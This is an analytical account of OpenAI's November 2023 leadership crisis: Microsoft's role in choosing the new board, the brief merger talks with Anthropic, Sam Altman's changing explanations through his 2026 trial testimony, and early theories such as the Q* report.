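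Nadella didn't want to use the plan either. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if "they go to our competition". California Insider quotes him as telling the jury that he had not wanted Altman and Brockman to start a separate company or recruiters to hire away the employees. On Monday evening, Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella wanted changes to how OpenAI was run because "surprises are bad". These public remarks fit his later testimony, since he would have had less reason to care about OpenAI's governance if he had expected its staff to leave for good.

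The alternative was a real fallback, but both men hoped to avoid it. It helped Altman even without being carried out, because employees could threaten to resign knowing that they had jobs to go to. They might not have had to start from nothing, either, since Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News, that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded.

Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and none of the published messages contradicts him. But he had offered to hire the entire staff and had helped turn down D'Angelo's proposal, so he could put heavy pressure on the directors without making that demand.

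### Who chose the new board

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and a five-member board looked possible. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Larry Summers, one other person and "you three", which suggests he expected Altman to be on the board. Altman said Summers was confirmed but the other seats were "still up in air". The executives then spent much of the day discussing candidates.

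The court first released this thread with most names blacked out. A fuller version came out when Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, and GeekWire reported more than a dozen names. The table lists some of the names that drew a clear reaction.

| Candidate | Background | Reaction from Microsoft | Joined OpenAI's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong strong no" | No |
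| Bing Gordon | Investor and former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney executive | Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix executive | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | March 2024 |
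| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | November 2023 |

Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. That concern is understandable for an investor, but it has little to do with whether either would have served the nonprofit's mission well. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board where it held no seat. According to GeekWire's report of his testimony, Nadella answered that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it.

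The outcome partly supports Nadella. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI initially appointed none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft had suggested. Altman instead proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith objected to Summers, calling him "so mercurial" and warning Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman said he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could "live with it". Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Summers joined the board.

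GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That description fits Greene and Gordon better than Summers, though the thread doesn't show that the old directors would have accepted either of them anyway. Microsoft could influence Altman with its objections, but it could not choose the board, and Altman could not choose it alone. He gave up a seat for himself and had to accept D'Angelo, who five days earlier had signed the document removing him.

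Smith's warning about Summers also suggests that Smith expected the other two directors to disagree about Altman, because on a board of three Summers would decide Altman's future only if they did. Smith presumably expected D'Angelo to vote against Altman and Taylor to vote for him. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to be impartial about Altman, and Smith, who was on Altman's side, seems to have judged Taylor similarly.

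According to GeekWire, the proposal put Taylor in charge of investigating the firing, so Altman was helping to choose the people who would oversee an inquiry into his own conduct. The old directors also had to agree to the names, but the thread contains none of their discussions, so it may make Altman's part in the choice look larger than it was.

None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with the "right sort of maturity" to ensure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Before the crisis, Toner and her colleagues had spent months trying to add a safety researcher to the board. In the published messages about their successors, neither Altman nor anyone at Microsoft raises the idea.

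## The talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic

While Microsoft was preparing a position for Altman, the directors who had fired him considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, its biggest startup rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have run the combined company. News of the idea leaked within days. Sutskever described the proposal under oath in 2025, and Toner then publicly called part of his account false.

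### The reports of November 2023

The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on Monday 20 November. A person with direct knowledge told its reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger after firing Altman, as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take Altman's job. Amodei quickly turned the job down because of his position at Anthropic. It was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion.

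In Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), two people briefed on the matter said that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. OpenAI declined to comment, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond.

The Information described the merger as an inducement for Amodei to run OpenAI. He was unlikely to leave a company he had co-founded to run its competitor, but a merger would have let him lead both. His reported reason for refusing therefore explains why he turned down the job alone better than it explains why he turned down the merger. Reuters gives no separate reason for his refusal of the merger.

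Palazzolo added in a newsletter for The Information that the idea "didn't get very far". She listed four executives whom the board had approached about the top job: Amodei, Shear, Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* says the board turned to Friedman, Wang and finally Shear after Amodei refused. Palazzolo's list does not give this order, so The Decoder may have inferred it, but Amodei almost certainly came before Shear, because Shear had the job by Sunday night.

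The anonymous sources may have had reasons to talk. The story made Anthropic look good because its rival had asked for help and it had refused. Altman's supporters could use the same story to show employees that the directors had been willing to hand their company to a competitor, as those employees decided that Monday whether to sign the letter against the board. Nobody has identified the sources, and either group could have supplied accurate information.

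### Why the Amodeis had left OpenAI

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the following year. The Information attributes their departure to differences over how to run an AI startup, given how fast the technology was advancing and its possible risks. Palazzolo's newsletter reported more specifically that Amodei and others thought OpenAI was commercialising its work too quickly.

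They had also fallen out with Altman. *The New York Times*, quoted in Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, reported that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They gave up and left when this failed, according to three people familiar with the attempt. During cross-examination at the 2026 trial, Altman heard a list of people who had called him a liar or a schemer, and Lopatto (2026) noted that both siblings were on it.

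Amodei had once demanded control of OpenAI's research, and the merger would have given him control of the whole company. Sutskever had thought the earlier demands unfair, so he was unlikely to welcome Amodei's return or to judge impartially the colleagues who were willing to discuss it.

### What Sutskever said under oath

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, brought up the merger proposal near the end of her questions. She had already asked about Toner's ties to people around Anthropic, which some critics of the old board cite to explain the firing. She asked Sutskever whether Anthropic had contacted any director in November 2023, and he said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. He said yes when she asked whether he knew of a proposal to merge.

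Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. But he then said that "they reached out with a proposal" to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. "They" most naturally means Anthropic, which would make the proposal Anthropic's idea, but one loosely worded sentence is weak evidence for that, especially given his uncertainty about who made contact.

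Sutskever first dated the merger proposal to Saturday 18 November, then said it could have been Sunday but was not Monday. He remembered a call on which Toner told the other directors about it, followed by a call with Anthropic's leaders. He was on the second call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side expressed excitement about a merger but also described the practical challenges it would face.

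Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. Asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." His old dispute with Amodei may be part of the reason. His testimony at the trial suggests another possible reason. He explained there why he had disliked Musk's much earlier proposal for Tesla to take over OpenAI. According to Lopatto, he said that "being absorbed into another company means to give up that dream", meaning a founder's dream of seeing a company flourish. The objection applies equally well to a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, though he was not talking about Anthropic.

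Sutskever said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was. When Eddy asked if all of them were, he said only that "none were unsupportive". He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but could not definitely remember anyone advocating the merger. He was giving his impression of their attitudes, and did not mention a vote or any argument they made.

Sutskever said the proposal went no further because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He did not know what they were, although he had been on the call where Anthropic discussed its difficulties. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

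His testimony is good evidence that the call with Anthropic took place and that he hated the idea of a merger. It is much weaker evidence of how the call came about, because he seems to have learned of the proposal from Toner and could easily have assumed that she was the person Anthropic had been dealing with.

Press reports said Amodei declined the proposal, while Sutskever testified that he remembered Anthropic being excited about it. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic's leaders were interested at first but said no after considering the difficulties. An anonymous source summarising this for a reporter might well have mentioned only the refusal.

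### Toner's denial and her testimony

After the deposition became public in November 2025, Toner replied "This part is false" in a social media post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She said she was not the one who set up the call between the board and Anthropic. She also disputed Sutskever's recollection that other directors had supported a merger.

Toner did not deny that there was a call or that she had told the other directors about the proposal, and she did not say who had arranged the call. If the board made the approach, as the 2023 reports said, and Toner did not arrange the call, as she said, then D'Angelo and McCauley are the most likely candidates, since Sutskever didn't want a merger. An intermediary could also have put the two sides in touch.

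The blogger thezvi found Toner's denial highly credible. He also said the board considered the merger extremely briefly and that it had nothing to do with the rest of the crisis. Toner is the better witness to whether she set up a call, but both she and Sutskever have reasons to slant their accounts of whether she and her colleagues supported a merger. Sutskever had by then publicly regretted his part in the firing, and it helped him to show that he had resisted its most unpopular possible consequence. Toner had spent two years answering claims that the directors were reckless with the company, and support for a merger with its rival would have made those claims harder to answer.

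In a recorded deposition played to jurors at the trial, Toner said the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to Field and Lopatto. She called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It is unclear from their brief report whether she meant the merger, the appointment or both.

This brings the two accounts closer together. A director can think an option worth considering without supporting it, and Sutskever, who did not want the merger, might have taken any willingness to discuss it as support. His weaker statement, that nobody was "unsupportive", is compatible with Toner's testimony. Whether the other directors did more than listen remains in dispute.

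Toner gave the deposition in the same year as she wrote the post, and may have given it first, so it would be a mistake to treat her testimony as a retreat from the post.

Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of an AOL article about the testimony, says that Toner described a late-night call, held while the entire executive team was threatening to resign, about a merger in which Amodei would have led OpenAI. It also says that Murati had become unwilling to serve as interim chief executive, which pushed the board towards more extreme options. According to the summary, McCauley testified that Murati got cold feet after employees revolted. Such a summary is poor evidence for exact wording or the order of events, but the general account is believable because Toner complained elsewhere in her testimony that Murati would not serve unless the board could justify its decision.

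Other witnesses have added very little. The extracts Heath published from Toner's and McCauley's depositions do not cover the talks. Field and Lopatto's notes on McCauley's recorded testimony don't mention Anthropic, nor do Lopatto's notes on Sutskever's appearance in court. None of this coverage includes an account from D'Angelo, Shear or either of the Amodeis. Of OpenAI's people, D'Angelo could give the most useful account, since he was a director throughout the weekend. Shear probably knows less firsthand, because the talks seem to have ended before he was appointed.

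### Where the accounts agree

| Question | Press reports, November 2023 | Sutskever | Toner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the board discuss a merger with Anthropic? | Yes, it approached Amodei | Yes, on a call with both Amodeis and at least one other person | Yes, the board discussed it | Agreed |
| Who initiated the talks? | OpenAI's board | Either Toner or Anthropic; he did not know which | She did not make the call happen | Disputed |
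| What was proposed? | A merger, with Amodei as chief executive | A merger, with Anthropic taking over the leadership | The board discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive | Agreed in outline; detailed terms unknown |
| Who on the board favoured it? | No individual director named | The other three were more supportive than he was, Toner most of all | Disagrees that the others supported it; "an option worth considering" | Disputed |
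| Why did it end? | Amodei declined | Anthropic raised practical obstacles | No reason reported | Unknown |
| How long did it last? | It "didn't get very far" | "Extremely briefly" | No length reported | Agreed that it was brief |

The reason the talks ended is not publicly known, because "declined" and "practical obstacles" are both too vague to explain much. Anthropic's leaders may have worried about investors, regulators, the months a merger would take, or acquiring a company whose staff were about to leave. Nobody on the call has publicly said which of these mattered, if any did.

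### Whether the directors had planned a merger all along

When the merger talks were reported in 2023, some readers suspected that the board had fired Altman to make the merger possible. On this theory, the directors wanted to merge, perhaps to slow the race between the two companies, and had to remove Altman first because he and Anthropic's founders were on such bad terms.

Later evidence counts heavily against this. The directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman, and of all of them he disliked the merger most. By his account, he heard about the proposal only after the firing, and Anthropic's leaders were still raising basic practical difficulties when he joined the call. The board had also named Murati interim chief executive on the Friday, which would have made little sense if the directors expected Amodei to take over that weekend.

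It is much more likely that the three independent directors turned to Anthropic because their first plan was failing than that they had secretly planned a merger. They could have hidden such a plan from Sutskever, but nothing in the published testimony or messages suggests that they did, and they would probably have found out beforehand whether Anthropic was willing. Amodei had worked at OpenAI in a senior role and already ran a similar company, so he was an obvious person to ask in an emergency, whatever the directors thought about AI safety.

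The proposal may have mattered more to how the crisis ended. Sutskever heard about it on Saturday or Sunday, and by Monday he had signed the letter demanding that the board resign. He gave the danger to OpenAI, rather than the merger, as his reason for changing sides. But he thought that letting another company absorb yours meant giving up on the dream behind it, so learning that his fellow directors were prepared to discuss a merger must have made it easier to leave their side.

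### How the coverage exaggerated the talks

In his deposition, Sutskever described one board call and one call with Anthropic about a merger, and said the discussions were extremely brief. No account mentions a price, a draft agreement or a vote, all of which would normally come well before two companies were close to merging. Marketing AI Institute wrote that the deposition shows "just how close the company came to merging" and called the talks a "failed plot", which is more dramatic than the testimony justifies.

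The same article says Sutskever identified Toner as "suggesting the merger", but he testified that she had told the directors about it and that he did not know who had contacted whom. The article also suggests that the practical obstacles were likely related to the two companies' investor agreements. That guess is reasonable, but it does not come from Sutskever, who said he did not know what the obstacles were.

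Aigazine made a more serious mistake by claiming that Sutskever "shut it down" because OpenAI's focus on profit clashed with Anthropic's emphasis on safety. He testified that Anthropic raised the obstacles, and the only reason he gave for opposing the merger was that he didn't want it. He was one of four remaining directors, so the other three could have outvoted him if they had all been determined to go ahead. He might have made a merger much less attractive by threatening to leave and take researchers with him, but he did not claim to have done so.

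## Sam Altman's own accounts, 2023 to 2026

No account puts Altman in the board's talks with Anthropic, and the directors also kept him out of the discussions that led to his dismissal. He knows firsthand what he told them and what he meant, but he can only infer why they acted. For two and a half years he spoke freely about how the firing had felt but said very little about the directors' charges. He gave his most direct published answers to those charges on 12 May 2026, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined him in Oakland.

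### No explanation in the first months

Brockman gave the first account of the firing from Altman's side, posting on the night of 17 November 2023 that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". In the posts that Fortune (2023) reported, he described who had joined which call and when, but gave no reason for the board's decision.

Altman's first long statement, in the messages he and Taylor sent to OpenAI's staff on 29 November, was generous to almost everyone. He wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and felt "zero ill will" towards him, thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort in reaching a settlement, and praised Murati for serving the company selflessly. He called the situation "unclear and unprecedented" and did not say why the board had fired him. He wanted Sutskever to stay at OpenAI, so he had reason to be gracious whatever he privately thought. He may also not have known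 yet how much of the directors' evidence had come from Murati.

In the same message, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, who he said had "put their lives on hold" to help during the crisis. He announced that they and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review of the events, and said he looked forward to working closely with them. Only Taylor and Summers ended up on the committee in charge of the review, so Altman had publicly thanked both of the people who oversaw the inquiry into his firing. Their help may have been just as useful to the old directors, but this was an awkward start for an independent inquiry. Altman also thanked Will Hurd, a former director. He had wanted to donate to Hurd's campaign, but Toner thought the donation improper.

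In an interview with The Verge, Altman repeatedly declined to say why he had lost his job. In the passage that OODA Loop reproduced, he said he welcomed the review and was "looking forward to learning more", which implies that he did not fully know the directors' reasons. PC Gamer mocked his evasions in an article titled *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions*.

Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*, described Altman as still a little in shock that December. Altman thought the experience would help him "be better" when people blamed him for jobs lost to AI. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*, reported from Davos the following month that the firing had caught him "off guard" and that he was done talking about it. WilmerHale was still interviewing witnesses that winter, which could explain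 Altman's silence as well as Toner's.

### The apology of March 2024

Altman first admitted a specific fault on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), he apologised for a dispute with a former board member that he could have handled "with more grace and care". The article does not name the board member, but it was very probably Toner, because the press had already reported in detail on his attempt to remove her.

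This apology for being ungracious did not amount to admitting Toner's more serious charge, that Altman had lied to other directors about McCauley's opinion of her.

On the same call, Altman complained of "people with an agenda" who leaked information to harm the company and "pit us against each other". *The New York Times* had named Murati and Sutskever as important sources for the board the day before. In the memo, Sutskever had accused Altman, in almost the same words, of pitting executives against one another.

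### The weekend as he told it to Lex Fridman

Later that month Altman gave his most detailed account of the five days to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he could not get "much in the way of answers" on the Friday, but accepted that the board had the right to fire him. After brief "confusion and rage", he began planning a small research effort on AGI. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they would fight the decision.

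Altman said two directors phoned him on Saturday morning. They told him they had not meant to destabilise things and asked to discuss his return. He did not want to go back at first, but then thought about OpenAI's staff, partners and shareholders and told the directors what he would need. For the rest of the weekend he kept hearing that a deal was almost done. The worst moment for him came on Sunday evening, when the board appointed another interim chief executive instead.

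Altman's texts from the weekend support parts of his account. He also recalled that two directors called him, which fits signs that the four directors disagreed about his return. He did not name the two, but D'Angelo was probably one of them, because he was soon proposing members for a new board.

Altman also told Fridman that he thought he had suggested Taylor for that board even before that weekend, which agrees with what McCauley later said under oath. Summers, he said, was one of the old directors' suggestions. So although the texts with Microsoft show Altman presenting the final list to Nadella and his colleagues, at least one name on it seems to have come from the directors who had fired him. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky a choice.

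In this version, Altman mostly responds to what other people start. The blogger thezvi argues instead that Altman could have helped with the transition, as he had said he would when the board fired him, but chose to fight at the risk of breaking up the company. Altman's later writing gives this some support. He thanked the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, for working "around the clock for days" and using "their vast networks" on his behalf, and it is unlikely that he took no part in an effort of that size. But he may have accepted defeat on Friday night and begun to fight on Saturday, once two directors had shown him that the decision was not final.

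Fridman never asked whether Altman had misled the board, and Altman did not raise the question. He attributed the firing to circumstances. He called the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under time pressure, and said too few of them had board experience. Sutskever later made similar criticisms under oath. Altman added that a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and that the board had shrunk from nine members to six because its members "couldn't agree on who to add". Toner also described a deadlock over new directors, but thought Altman had done a lot to cause it.

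Altman said only this about his own conduct: "you could make all kinds of comments" on how much he should have trusted the directors or what he should have done differently, without offering any himself.

### "Reflections" and a failure of governance

Altman returned to the subject in January 2025 in "Reflections", an essay on his blog that he said the journalist Josh Tyrangiel had "sort of" prompted. Altman (2025) wrote that the board fired him "by surprise on a video call" and published its announcement as soon as the call ended. He was in a hotel room in Las Vegas, and it felt "like a dream gone wrong".

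Altman called the crisis "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had apologised to one former director before, but this was the first time he accepted a share of the blame for the crisis itself. He added that he wished he had done things differently, but did not say which things. As both chief executive and a director, he could have failed at governance by misleading his colleagues, by leaving three board seats empty, or by letting his relations with the independent directors go bad. His statement is therefore consistent both with Toner's charges and with the view that they were baseless.

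Altman also wrote that "none of us" had received a satisfactory explanation of the firing. This is too broad if "us" includes Murati, who had texted him during the crisis that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. Perhaps she never passed on the details, or he did not find them satisfactory. But Toner had publicly listed her main examples seven months before his January 2025 essay, which mentions none of them.

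### What he admitted in April 2026

The *New Yorker* investigation came out in early April 2026. A few days later, at 3:45 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. That afternoon Altman published a post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length.

Altman wrote that he was not proud of "being conflict-averse", which he said had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He was also not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which he said had led to "a huge mess for the company". He called himself a flawed person and apologised to people he had hurt.

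Altman conceded more about his own behaviour in this statement than in any earlier one. He discussed his dealings with the whole board instead of one director, and he admitted to a lasting fault of character. A Y Combinator partner had described the same fault to Hagey when partly defending Altman. Altman did not link it to any particular incident, but it offers an innocent explanation for much of what Sutskever and Murati complained about.

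Altman's admission that he avoided conflict was convenient, because it came less than three weeks before a trial in which Musk's lawyers were going to call him a liar, and avoiding conflict is a much smaller offence than lying to a board. But the post reads like something he wrote in anger and distress, and he said he had been lying awake that night, so he may not have weighed every word for its effect on a jury.

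### The cross-examination on honesty

The jurors probably had few fixed opinions about Altman and would learn about him largely from witnesses. The Ringer (2026) reported that nearly everyone who filled out the jury questionnaire knew of Musk, but only a handful were familiar with Altman.

Molo first asked Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Most reports quote Altman's answer as "I believe so", but The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he paused and said "I think so". According to Futurism, Molo asked if he didn't know, and Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes."

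Musk's lawyer, Molo, repeatedly rephrased his question about Altman's honesty. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) has the fullest account of the exchange. When asked, Altman said the jury should believe him. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie. According to The Mendocino Voice, when Molo asked whether he had misled or deceived people he worked with, Altman gave no direct answer at first, but finally said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

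Few truthful people could say they had never lied, so the admission means little. His reluctance to answer the narrower question about people he worked with is more interesting, but it also has an innocent explanation, since a flat "no" would have invited Molo to produce counterexamples.

Molo then named four of Altman's former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived people. DW reported that Molo also cited McCauley's charge of a "toxic culture of lying" and said seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy. Altman said he was not aware of what the four witnesses had said but did not agree with it.

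This was a weak denial, because Altman said he didn't know what the accusations were and so could do little to rebut them. Jurors had watched the recorded testimony of three of the four less than a week before. Altman may not have followed it closely, or his lawyers may have told him not to comment on its details.

Molo also asked whether Altman was someone who tells people what he thinks they want to hear, "whether they're true or not". Murati had made nearly the same complaint. Daily Journal does not report a direct reply, but Altman's testimony about Musk is relevant. When Musk complained by text that Microsoft's 2023 investment was a "bait and switch", Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad." In court he explained that he had only been trying to calm Musk down. Most people have soothed an angry colleague this way, and it is not much of a lie, but by Altman's own account it is an example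 of the habit Murati had complained about.

An older exhibit showed that Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman as early as September 2017, when they wrote to him that they did not trust his judgments during the negotiations over the company's structure, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked about his political goals, and Altman told the court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. The message makes it more believable that Sutskever's doubts in 2023 were not a sudden reaction to losing influence. But Brockman shared those doubts in 2017 and still became Altman's closest ally, so it was possible to overcome them.

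### What he told the jury about the firing

Molo repeatedly raised the board's statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added, "they asked me to come back the next morning." He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying. According to The Mendocino Voice, he attributed it all to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

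Toner might partly share his doubts, since she testified that the directors' grounds were broader than dishonesty. But according to OpenAI's own summary, WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement "accurately recounted" its decision and rationales.

Altman makes a poor argument when he suggests that the directors cannot have been very worried about his candour if they wanted him back within a day. He had earlier told Fridman that only two of the four had called him, and that they did so because they had not meant to destabilise the company. On that account, they were reacting to the damage the firing had caused. They could have thought him dishonest and still decided that OpenAI would not survive without him.

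Altman's most important answer, reported by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*, was "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also spoke of "misunderstandings". He was denying that he meant to mislead the directors, not saying that what he told them was accurate. He could have given the same answer if he was wrong about the GPT-4 approvals but believed what he told the board. Much of the remaining disagreement between him and the former directors is therefore about what he knew and intended, and nobody has published documents that would settle it.

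Altman described the events of 2023 as an "incredible betrayal". He said he had been so upset that he almost did not return, but had been willing to "run back into a burning building to try to save it". One of his conditions was that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". A chief executive can fairly ask for directors he can work with, but the old directors, who had accused him of resisting their oversight, would have seen the same attitude in this condition. When Molo asked whether Altman, who now sits on the board that chooses the chief executive, would ever fire himself, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so".

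When Molo listed more people and government bodies to whom Altman had supposedly lied, the judge reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". She also stopped him from asking about the *New Yorker* article, according to Tech Brew. Altman's lawyers then accused Molo in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". They had a point, since a question can leave an impression even if nobody proves what it assumes. But their complaint applies more to the older stories from Altman's career than to the accounts of the four colleagues, who had testified under oath.

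### His answers to particular charges

Altman's best-known reply to a specific charge concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund. In a comment that thezvi reproduced in March 2024, Gwern summarised Altman as saying that putting the fund in his own name had saved some paperwork, and that he then forgot to transfer it to OpenAI. Gwern is a critic and was paraphrasing, so the wording is not Altman's. The explanation is plausible for a fund that OpenAI set up in a hurry. It accounts for why he owned the fund but does not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

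In an exchange at the trial about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in, Altman said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had recused himself where appropriate. Axios lists the payments firm Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion among those companies. It is not clear from the reports whether his answer covered the fund. If he meant to include it, his account contradicts Toner's, and D'Angelo's emails to the board about the fund should show who is right.

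Altman also confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which invested in the company, according to Bloomberg Government. Toner had complained that he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and in 2023 he told a Senate committee that he had no equity in it. His statement to the Senate may have been true of shares in his own name, but it left out an indirect interest that a senator or a fellow director would have wanted to know about. A stake of this kind could still be too small to influence anyone.

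Reports of Altman's testimony include no specific answer from him about the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India, the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo, or what he told Sutskever about McCauley. His denial that he was trying to deceive the board covers all four in principle, but it cannot be checked against any of them.

### How his account changed

| When | Why the board fired him | Fault he admitted | How he described the directors or their conduct |
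|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Declined to say | None | Thanked them; "zero ill will" towards Sutskever |
| March 2024 | Time pressure and inexperience | Too little "grace and care" with one director | "Well-meaning people on the whole" |
| January 2025 | "A big failure of governance" | A share in that failure | "Well-meaning" |
| April 2026 | A conflict with the board | Avoiding conflict and handling himself badly | "Well-meaning people I cared about" |
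| May 2026 | Miscommunication and lost trust | Denied trying to deceive the board | "Incredible betrayal" |

Altman has always said that the firing surprised him and that he got no proper explanation at the time. This is the most reliable part of his story, because his opponents confirm most of it. Toner admitted that the directors never asked for his side, and WilmerHale found that they had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

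In 2024 Altman admitted fault in one bad-tempered dispute, and in 2026 he admitted to a general fault, but he has never publicly identified an untrue statement that he made to the board. He may have admitted more because he had reflected honestly, but his admissions also followed public disclosures. Each new book or investigation made it harder for him to present the crisis as a mistake by inexperienced directors.

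Altman's accounts of the directors grew harsher over time. He told Fridman that the dominant emotion of that weekend was "love, not hate", but told jurors that he had been angry and hurt. A person can feel betrayed by people who meant well, so he may have been sincere both times. But when he spoke to Fridman in early 2024, Sutskever and Murati still worked for him, and harsh words would have made working together harder. By the time he spoke of betrayal, both ran competing companies and had testified against him.

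### Colleagues who defended him

The strongest character evidence in Altman's favour comes from people who had disagreed with him. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a long defence of Altman two days after the crisis ended (Achiam, 2023). He said he had been suspicious of anyone who supported commercialising OpenAI's work, including Altman and Brockman, and had criticised them harshly. At an open staff meeting in 2020, he told Altman that releasing a product was a terrible idea. "A normal CEO would (should) have fired me," he wrote. Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice. Achiam worried for a long time that he was in trouble, but he never was.

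Achiam's account is firsthand and specific, and it counts against one part of Murati's. Unnamed sources said she had told the directors that Altman undermined people who resisted him. Achiam resisted him in public and says he met only generosity. But he was not competing with Altman for authority and could not vote him out, so his experience may reveal little about how Altman treated senior executives and directors. He also does not address what Altman told the board. He was writing while OpenAI's staff were celebrating Altman's return, and the two were still on good terms in 2025, when Altman thanked him for reading a draft of an essay.

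In March 2024 Taylor said the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. He and Summers had heard WilmerHale's findings, so they knew more about the evidence than almost any other defender of Altman. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was also on that board. But deciding that Altman should lead OpenAI is different from deciding whether he told the truth about GPT-4 in 2022. The directors also knew that after the previous board fired him, most employees threatened to quit and he returned within days.

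Other admirers praise Altman's abilities more than his candour. The Ringer quotes Paul Graham of Y Combinator, who wrote that you could drop Altman on an island full of cannibals and return in five years to find that "he'd be the king". Graham meant this as a compliment, but it might not have reassured an independent director.

### How much weight his word can carry

Altman had more to lose than anyone else in the case from admitting that he had lied to the board. Musk was asking the court to remove him and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an admission would have damaged both his defence and his company. A chief executive in his position would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so the denial alone is weak evidence. Testifying under oath makes it slightly more credible, but he was firmest about his own intentions, and it is very hard to prove that someone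 lied about those.

Altman deserves more trust on details that did not benefit him, such as the old directors' role in suggesting Summers, and on admissions against his own interest. OpenAI's own records could support his account of the disputed statements about safety reviews better than any further interview. If he was as candid as he says, publishing them would be the simplest way to show it.

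## How the first explanations of the firing fared

Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the directors, in their haste to fire Altman, had not planned for the disbelief that followed. They gave no examples of what he had done wrong, so other people offered their own explanations, most of them within days. Sworn testimony now makes those explanations much easier to judge.

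### A dangerous discovery called Q*

On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that a scientific breakthrough had helped bring about his dismissal. According to the report, several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". With vast computing resources, the new model could solve some maths problems at the level of grade-school students, and one source said this had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Researchers had also drawn attention to an "AI scientist" team, formed from two earlier groups, that was trying to improve models' reasoning so that the models could eventually do scientific work.

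The evidence was thin, since Reuters relied on two unnamed people, had not seen the letter and got no reply from the staff who wrote it. In an early version carried by NDTV, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", but it later called them only "key developments" before the firing. Both versions describe the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances.

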